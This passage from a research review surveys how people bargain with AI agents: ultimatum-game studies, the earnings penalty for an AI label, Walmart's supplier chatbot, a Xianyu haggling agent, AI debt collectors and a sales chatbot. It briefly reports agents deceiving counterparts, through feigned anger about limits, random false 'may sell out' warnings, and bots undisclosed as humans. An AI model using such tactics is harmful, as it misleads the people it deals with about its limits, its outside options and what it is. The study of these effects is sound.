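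Ozkes et al. (2024), in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, report a similar effect in the single-offer ultimatum game. Participants generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, whether the algorithm imitated people, maximised its own gains or was not explained, but they were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person.

Over the ten rounds of the Osaka experiment, people also came to offer less and accept more. In the last five rounds, those facing the model were significantly more likely to accept an unequal offer than those facing people, even after allowing for the size of the offer. Afterwards, people who had faced the model reported less anger and disappointment, and fewer said they had refused or retaliated against unfair offers. Fu and colleagues think that people come to see a low offer from a person as a deliberate slight and a low offer from a machine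 as less blameworthy. If so, an agent could push people somewhat further than a person could, provided they meet it often enough.

### People with an AI label

GPT-5.4 bargained differently from the Osaka students, so that experiment can't fully separate the effect of facing a machine from the effect of what the machine did. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) used only human players. They recruited 2,234 people in the United States, put them in groups of three and labelled some of them as AI on the other players' screens. Nobody knew their own label.

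Each group divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Players could not talk. They moved a marker on a triangular grid, where each cell stood for one division of the points. A deal became final when at least two players stayed on the same cell for ten seconds, so two players could agree and leave the third with nothing. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes. One randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus.

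In groups that contained both labels, players labelled human earned £0.879 a round and players labelled AI earned £0.725, about 18% less. The gap was £0.223 when two of the three players had the human label and £0.117 when two had the AI label. The gap did not shrink noticeably over the ten rounds, although players kept the same partners and could see how they behaved.

The gap began with the opening proposals. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered 3.33 points to the "human" and 2.39 to the "AI". Players who did not know they were labelled AI also offered more to the "human", 3.23 points compared with 2.58 for the "AI".

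Other players also included the "AI" in slightly fewer final agreements, 83.5% compared with 88.2% for players labelled human. When it was included, it received £0.873 on average, compared with £0.996. Godazgar and colleagues attribute about 71% of the total gap to these worse terms and 29% to exclusion. Even when all three players accepted a deal, those labelled AI earned about £0.12 less.

People may have offered less because they thought a machine deserved less or because they expected it to settle for less, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Afterwards, 9.2% of participants said they had doubted that the "AI" players were machines. Such doubt probably made the measured gap smaller than if everyone had believed the labels.

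Half of the design tested whether an AI gets better treatment when it represents a person. Some participants read that AI players acted independently, and others that the AI was making decisions on behalf of a human player. The gap was £0.160 in the first case and £0.148 in the second, not a significant difference. Opening offers in the Osaka study also did not rise when a person might benefit. Someone who sends an agent to bargain for her could therefore get worse terms because it is labelled as AI, even if it bargains exactly as she would.

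### When ChatGPT decides for a real person

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found the same pattern with a real language model and a real beneficiary. In their online experiment, 2,905 people played five short games in pairs, and ChatGPT made some of the decisions for one member of the pair, who kept the resulting earnings. In the ultimatum game, people offered 4.53 on average when ChatGPT would answer, about 6% less than the 4.81 they offered when the other person would. They also trusted and cooperated less in the other games. It made no difference whether the other person had chosen to use ChatGPT or the researchers had assigned it at random, and letting the model take that person's stated preferences into account did not help either.

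As responders, people set a slightly higher minimum acceptable offer when ChatGPT made the proposal (4.17 compared with 4.12). The difference is statistically significant but only about 1%. A person always benefited in this experiment, so the result conflicts with the Osaka finding that people accept more from a machine when a person benefits. This may be because everyone in the Osaka experiment stood to gain if others accepted the model's offers, while here each person was dividing money with a partner who had ChatGPT's help.

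Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025), in *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*, found clearer resistance to machines over 21 rounds of the ultimatum game. People rejected offers that gave them the smaller share more often when the offers came from an AI than when they came from a person, and they felt worse about the AI's offers. They rejected offers that gave them the larger share more often when those came from a person. People apparently dislike taking too much from another human but mind less when they take it from a machine.

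These experiments don't support the idea that people readily accept a bad division because a machine proposed it. Acceptance was about the same for machines as for people in Osaka and in the study by Ozkes et al., slightly lower for ChatGPT, and lower for the machine over Borthakur and colleagues' 21 rounds. The Osaka participants did become more tolerant in later rounds, which points the other way, but the model there never proposed a large share for itself. Borthakur and colleagues' participants judged a wider range of offers, so both results may be right.

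Being generous may not help a machine much either. In 2021, Karpus and colleagues described "algorithm exploitation", in which people take advantage of cooperative machines. The follow-up, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), confirms that people generally cooperate less with a machine when they know it is one, but finds that this is not true in every culture. These findings matter for the weak-bargainer reading because many language models make concessions and get little in return. A person who feels no obligation to return a machine's favours would benefit from such a model even without trying to trick it.

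### Where people do yield

Everyone in the games above could see exactly how many points there were and how many the other side would keep. Someone buying a used car knows neither number, so she has to guess what the car is worth, and she may assume that an algorithm knows better.

*Bargaining with algorithms* (Shen and Jin, 2024) reports five studies of negotiations between businesses, between consumers, and between businesses and consumers. People made counteroffers closer to the original offer when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person, because they believed the algorithm was precise and well informed about the market. Suppose a seller asks $500 for a bicycle. A buyer might answer a human seller with $400, but answer an algorithm with $450 because she takes the $500 as an estimate of the bicycle's value. If they then split the difference, she pays $475 to the algorithm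 and $450 to the person.

The effect was stronger among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds, and it weakened when the researchers cast doubt on the algorithm's accuracy. A company could gain most from the customers who can least afford it. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on the price. If the algorithm's $500 is a good market estimate, the buyer is right to trust it. But a company that sets the algorithm to open high profits from a predictable error, without having to make a false statement. The studies only described scenarios to participants, though, and a buyer spending her own money might check other prices first.

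This account also fits Chen and Huang's experiment, in which models got better prices from retailers who bore the inventory risk and so could not easily tell what a good price was. The experiment did not measure perceived expertise, so the connection is only plausible.

Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, found that consumers resist unfavourable treatment less when it comes from an AI, and give an AI less credit for treating them well. They suggest that companies have a reason to use machines for disappointing offers and people for pleasant ones. Borthakur and colleagues found what seems to be the opposite, that people reject bad offers more often when they come from an AI. The results may differ because a person in an ultimatum game sees that the machine is keeping the larger share, while a consumer usually sees only a price and may be disappointed without knowing that anyone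 has gained at her expense. The fixed-pie lie also depends on the person not knowing this.

### Anger from a machine

An agent's displays of emotion can also affect how much people concede. In *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents* (de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, 2011), people negotiated over several issues with agents that expressed anger, happiness or neither, in text or through facial expressions. Participants conceded more to the angry agents than to the happy ones, even though they knew they were negotiating with a computer.

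People may concede to an angry program because they read anger as information about how far the other side will move, whether that side is a person or a machine. *The Influence of Emotion Expression on Perceptions of Trustworthiness in Negotiation* (Antos, de Melo and colleagues, 2011) offers some support for this. Emotion had little influence on people's decisions in a negotiation when it carried no useful new information. People also preferred to deal again with agents whose expressions matched their behaviour, so an agent that looks angry but keeps conceding will probably soon stop intimidating them.

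On this explanation, displayed anger works much like a claim about a reservation price. An agent that would accept 40 points but shows anger at an offer of 45 misleads the other side about its limits. Cena, the aggressive agent in the first Human-Agent League, and Pilot, in its last round, both used anger this way. Neither experiment compared the agent with an otherwise identical calm one, so the earlier studies by de Melo and colleagues are better evidence that anger itself wins concessions.

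A character's emotional expressions seem to influence people's decisions more when people believe that another person, rather than a computer, controls the character. *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions*, by de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale, compared the two cases and found this tendency.

### Agents that passed as people

The Facebook bots and Cicero, in its 2022 games, played against people who did not know they faced a program. Dvorak and colleagues' experiment suggests that those people would have treated the programs much like humans. Participants who knew only that the other person could have handed the decision to ChatGPT behaved much as they did towards a known human, although they expected others to use the model, and others did so in 41% of cases. Suspecting that a partner might be a machine seems to have much less effect than knowing it. Outside raters also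 could not tell ChatGPT's decisions from people's unless they saw written justifications.

People who didn't know they were negotiating with a bot therefore made the offers they would make to another person. They would probably have offered less if they had known. If disclosure had cut the strongest Facebook bot's score by 8%, the size of the gap in Osaka's opening offers, its average would have fallen from 4.6 points to about 4.2, the same as its partners' average.

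Disclosure could also have helped the Facebook bot, mainly by keeping more people from walking away. People in Osaka were less angry at the model than at each other, and they seldom let talks with it fail. The Facebook bot averaged 8 points per completed deal, so if another 5% of its talks had ended in agreement, it would have gained the 0.4 points it might have lost from lower offers. But GPT-5.4 made moderate offers and followed its refusals with generous ones, while the Facebook bot repeated the same demand. People who forgive a machine for an unequal offer might still give up on one that ignores what they write.

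In Wongkamjan and colleagues' experiment, players knew that a bot was present and trusted it less than they trusted each other, but Cicero still won most of its games. In 2022, it earned its 25.8% share of the score against players who trusted it as they would a human, and it might have scored lower if they had been told a bot was playing.

The same problem affects the human baseline. If one group knows it faces a person and the other faces a bot it believes is a person, the difference between the groups measures the bot's skill. If the second group knows it faces a bot, the difference also includes the effect of the label. Researchers can separate the two effects by randomly labelling both human and AI opponents as either a person or a bot. The three-player experiment did this only for human opponents, and the Osaka experiment labelled every opponent truthfully. Passing a language model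 off as a person would complete the design. This is now easy in a short text conversation, since *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) found that people could not tell current models from humans.

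## Do the laboratory gaps appear with real money?

There is little evidence so far that AI agents take more from people than human negotiators do when the money is real. Companies that use chatbots to bargain with suppliers report savings, but the published figures include no comparison with human buyers. Researchers have compared machines with people in debt collection, where the machines collected less money. A field experiment on a Chinese second-hand marketplace could test haggling directly, but its registry entry gives no results.

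### Walmart's suppliers

The best-documented case is Walmart's use of a chatbot from Pactum, a company that automates contract negotiations. Van Hoek and colleagues described the first trial in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2022, and Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) quotes their main figures. For three months, Walmart Canada used the chatbot to negotiate with minor suppliers of things its shops use but don't sell, such as carts and fleet services. Walmart often didn't negotiate its standard contracts with these suppliers.

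Walmart invited 100 suppliers and reached an agreement with 64% of them, above its target of 20%. The talks took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days.

These savings came from contracts that Walmart might otherwise not have renegotiated. In an interview with Procurement Magazine (2026), Pactum said that companies lack the staff to negotiate with the vast majority of their suppliers. That makes the chatbot useful, but it also means that nobody knows what a human buyer would have got from the same suppliers.

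The suppliers' losses are also unknown. If a supplier charges $100,000 for goods that cost it $90,000, a 1.5% price cut would lose it $1,500, or 15% of its profit. The suppliers may have received something more valuable in return, and according to the article's summary each side gained something it valued, but the quoted figures cover only Walmart's gains.

About 75% of suppliers preferred Walmart's chatbot to a human negotiator, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. They may have had good reasons, such as faster replies, but satisfaction is weak evidence of a good deal. In Project Deal, people whose agents ran on the weaker model also rated their deals as fair.

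All these figures come from the companies' own projects. Walmart and Pactum ran the pilot together, and Fox Business reports a larger claim from Pactum, an average saving of 3% from negotiating with 2,000 suppliers at once.

More recent accounts add examples but no independent measurements. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, write that Walmart now lets AI settle replenishment terms for some frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, and that Vodafone achieved "significant savings", but give no amounts. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run such agents at scale and that the contracts are binding. CAPS Research's *CAPS News* (2026) announces a white paper on why many pilots stall, and attributes this to fragmented data, weak governance and limited readiness.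 If companies mostly publicise the pilots that worked, the published savings will overstate what a typical company can expect.

### Haggling over second-hand goods

On Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, individual sellers haggle with buyers by chat. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that haggles for the seller. It first works out the buyer's offer from the chat, including offers such as "20% off". It then predicts the buyer's next move and decides whether to make a counteroffer, hold firm or accept. It draws the price of any counteroffer at random from a range based on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's lowest price. Finally, it writes the message, using a persuasive tactic chosen at random.

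One of the tactics is to warn the buyer that the item may sell out soon or that its price may rise. Since the agent picks tactics at random, it can give this warning whether or not anyone else is interested. If its seven options, including using no tactic, are equally likely on every turn, an agent that sends five messages has a 54% chance of giving the warning at least once (1 − (6/7)⁵). Kong and colleagues do not report how often these warnings were true or whether buyers believed them. A false warning would misrepresent the seller's outside option, much as Pilot did in the Human-Agent League.

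Thousands of sellers tried the agent, but the published results come from a separate evaluation, in which GPT-4o judged whether a sale had taken place and at what price. The full agent closed 69.3% of talks and a plain language model closed 55.3%. To measure how good the price was, Kong and colleagues calculated:

(deal price − seller's lowest price) / (asking price − seller's lowest price)

The agent averaged 15.4% and the plain model 4.8%. If a seller asks 500 yuan for a bicycle but would accept 400, a score of 15.4% corresponds to a price of about 415 yuan. The paper describes a higher score as better for the buyer, but under its formula a higher score means a higher price. If the average counts failed talks as zero, the typical deal was higher, at about 422 yuan. Either way, the agent gave up most of the room between the asking price and the seller's minimum.

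The buyer's limit is unknown, so what looks like weak bargaining may not be. If the buyer would have paid at most 420 yuan, a price of 415 gave the seller three quarters of the surplus. There was also no group of human sellers to compare the agent with. Kong and colleagues' main argument for the agent is that individual sellers are often away when a buyer writes, so an agent that replies at once can make sales they would have missed. This would benefit both sides even if the agent haggled no better than its owner.

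*Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark from the same company, scores how well models keep track of what a buyer wants over a long conversation. A seller's agent needs this skill, but Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations suggest that it isn't enough for an agent to bargain well.

Deng (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, registered an experiment on Xianyu that has the human baseline missing from Kong and colleagues' work. In this experiment the AI helps the buyer. The plan was for 100 participants to contact the sellers of 2,000 real listings. For each type of product, a participant picks four listings, and a computer assigns each of them to a different condition:

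- The participant bargains without AI.
- AI provides information, but the participant writes the messages.
- AI provides information and writes the messages, which the participant may not edit.
- AI provides information and writes the messages, and the participant may edit them.

Each person therefore bargains under all four conditions, so differences in haggling skill largely cancel out. Comparing the second and third conditions would show whether AI writes better bargaining messages than people do when both have the same information.

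The main outcomes are whether the seller makes any price concession and the discount as a share of the posted price (15% if the price drops from 200 yuan to 170). These measure what the seller gave up more directly than the outcomes in the other real-money haggling studies described here, although a seller who inflated the posted price may have lost nothing. A lower counteroffer counts as a success even if no sale follows, so an agent could score well by winning concessions in negotiations that end without a deal.

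The registry entry dates from February 2026 and lists the trial as ongoing, with an end date of 31 May. Some of the "human" sellers in Deng's trial may also be using a bargaining agent. Random assignment would spread those sellers evenly across the four conditions, but the results would then come from a mixture of people and machines.

### Machines that collect debts

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese consumer lender that uses both AI and human callers to chase late payments. The AI spoke in a synthetic voice that borrowers could easily recognise as a machine's. It sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script.

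Each month, the company randomly selected 10% of the borrowers who were late for the second time and still owed more than 300 yuan (about $42) on their loan. It assigned half of them to human callers throughout. The AI called the other half from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and people called them after that.

Choi and colleagues measured the money collected as a share of the overdue amount. They discounted later payments at 24% a year, so 100 yuan that arrived a month late counted as about 98. On the first day of calls, the AI collected 9 percentage points less than people did, and by the fifth day it was 12 points behind. Once human callers took over, the gap fell to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 by day 30, and it was still 0.7 points after a year.

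A second comparison covers borrowers who heard from the AI for much longer. The company left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan with the AI permanently and passed larger ones to people by the sixth day. Borrowers who owed 299 yuan should be much like those who owed 301, so Choi and colleagues compared debts on either side of that cutoff. The AI's shortfall reached 9 percentage points after about a month and was still around 5 points after a year.

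People called more often than the AI, but Choi and colleagues estimate that the longer intervals between the AI's calls account for only about 1.7 points of the 8.8-point gap on the first day. Human callers were also more likely to ring a borrower's parents or colleagues. After the company stopped all such calls in the first few days, the gap narrowed from 13.3 points to 9.4 by the fourth day.

The rest may be due to how people treat a promise to a machine. In the first call each borrower answered, the AI was 21 percentage points less likely than a human caller to obtain a promise to pay. Among borrowers who promised, those who promised the AI were 20 points less likely to pay by the end of the day. The two groups may not be fully comparable, because the AI counted only promises to pay the same day, while human callers also accepted promises to pay the next day. But the borrowers who promised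 a human caller had more time to pay and still paid sooner.

The AI also seems to have damaged the company's relationship with its borrowers. Those who spoke to it for just four days were 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth. Borrowers who first heard from an inexperienced human caller also paid less at first but soon caught up. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that contact with a machine does unusual damage, although they note that even the weakest human callers did much better than the AI.

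### How far a debt resembles a deal

Collecting a debt is only partly like bargaining. Unlike a house seller, who can break off talks and keep the house, a borrower who hangs up still owes the money, and staying in default brings late fees and eventually a damaged credit record. The amount is fixed and there are no other issues to trade, so a caller can't find a deal that suits both sides better.

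Only the timing of payment and the waiver of some charges were negotiable. The AI first asked for payment within two hours and could extend that only to the end of the day. The company sometimes waived late charges, but only for borrowers more than ten days overdue. The experiment therefore shows how well an AI can press people to pay, but provides little evidence of how well it can bargain.

This result bears on the toughness interpretation because repeated demands for payment are a form of pressure, and borrowers yielded less when the pressure came from a machine. The borrowers already knew what they owed, so unlike the buyers in Shen and Jin's scenarios, they had no reason to defer to the AI as better informed.

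Borrowers didn't necessarily benefit when the AI collected less. Late fees accrue at 0.1% a day on top of the loan's interest, so some people who ignored the AI ended up paying more. The extra averaged only 0.7% of the overdue amount, but a few borrowers paid 10% to 30% more. Choi and colleagues didn't measure what it cost borrowers to find the money or whether the callers' warnings were accurate.

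The AI callers in this study date from 2021 and 2022. Newer language models can hold a much more flexible conversation, but they may concede too much, which a scripted caller has little room to do. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) tested automated debt negotiations and found that language models tended to concede more than human negotiators did.

### A disclosed machine in online shops

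A trial of a sales chatbot suggests that people don't always resist a machine they recognise. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, reports on Javo, a language model that his company trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Javo introduced itself as an AI. On 20 websites with human sales staff, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with Javo bought, booked or otherwise became customers, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with staff. Javo cost 1.8% as much per conversation as staff did.

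The company randomly assigned visitors to Javo or to staff, but visitors chose whether to start a chat, so the two groups of chatters may have differed. The results also come from the company that sells the product. Javo could not offer discounts or terms outside the shop's policy, so the task was selling rather than bargaining.

Javo's customers were considering something they might want, while the Chinese borrowers faced a demand for money they already owed. An earlier experiment by Luo and colleagues complicates this explanation, because its customers also received an attractive offer. Choi and colleagues report that AI callers in that experiment sold loan renewals as well as skilled staff did, but their success fell by about 80% when they disclosed at the start that they were machines. Customers may have become more used to chatbots since 2019, or they may mind a machine less in a text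 chat they opened themselves than in an unexpected phone call.

| Case | Random assignment | Human baseline | Measure of the other side's loss | Check for deception | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart's suppliers | None reported | None | None beyond Walmart's own gains | None reported | Walmart and Pactum |
| Xianyu selling agent | None reported | None | Price, but not the buyer's limit | None reported | Alibaba staff |
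| Xianyu buyers' experiment | Yes | Yes | Discount from the posted price | None registered | University researcher; no results in the registry |
| Debt collection | Yes | Yes | Late fees only | None reported | University researchers, from the lender's records |
| Online shops | Yes | Yes | Returns, cancellations and complaints | Count of unsupported product claims | The chatbot's vendor |

### Why a market might shrink or widen the gap

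Someone who can deal with another party has less to lose to a skilled agent. Suppose a seller would accept 400 yuan for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to 500. If the seller's agent takes 60% of the 100-yuan surplus, as GPT-5 did in the property sale, the buyer pays 10 yuan more than he would with an even split. Now suppose he finds the same bicycle elsewhere for 430 yuan. He will now pay at most 430, so the surplus falls to 30 yuan, and with the same 60% share going to the agent he pays only 3 yuan more than with an even split.

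This protection is weaker for a small supplier that depends on one large customer. It can refuse the chatbot's terms, but it may struggle to replace the business, while the customer loses little if one of 2,000 suppliers walks away. This difference would favour the large company even if its chatbot bargained no better than a person. An agent can also hold out for as long as its owner likes, because running it costs little. A human buyer with many other contracts to settle might concede just to finish.

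Repeated dealings could make the gap smaller or larger. The borrowers' missed payments show that a bad first contact can still hurt a company a year later. Herold and colleagues' competitive chatbot also left suppliers less willing to deal with the buyer again. Walmart's published savings don't show whether any suppliers later raised their prices or left.

An agent learns from each negotiation. Revilla and Saenz report that Maersk's system got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier, although a human expert approved the final agreement. A supplier whose sales staff change may remember less about earlier talks than the agent does.

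A company has more reason to protect its reputation than someone selling a used bicycle. If a retailer's agent lies to its suppliers, they can compare notes or complain to the retailer. A buyer on Xianyu who learns that nobody else wanted the bicycle would probably never have dealt with that seller again anyway, so the seller loses little. The lie would mostly harm other sellers, because if thousands of agents warn that an item is about to sell out, buyers will learn to ignore the warning even when it is true.

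However, an AI agent that gets slightly worse terms than a person can still be more profitable for a company if it costs far less to run. Choi and colleagues found that after deducting callers' pay, the AI did about as well as human callers on the smallest debts but still did worse when the analysis gave larger debts more weight. People with small sums at stake are therefore the most likely to face an AI, and they also have the least reason to spend time checking its claims.
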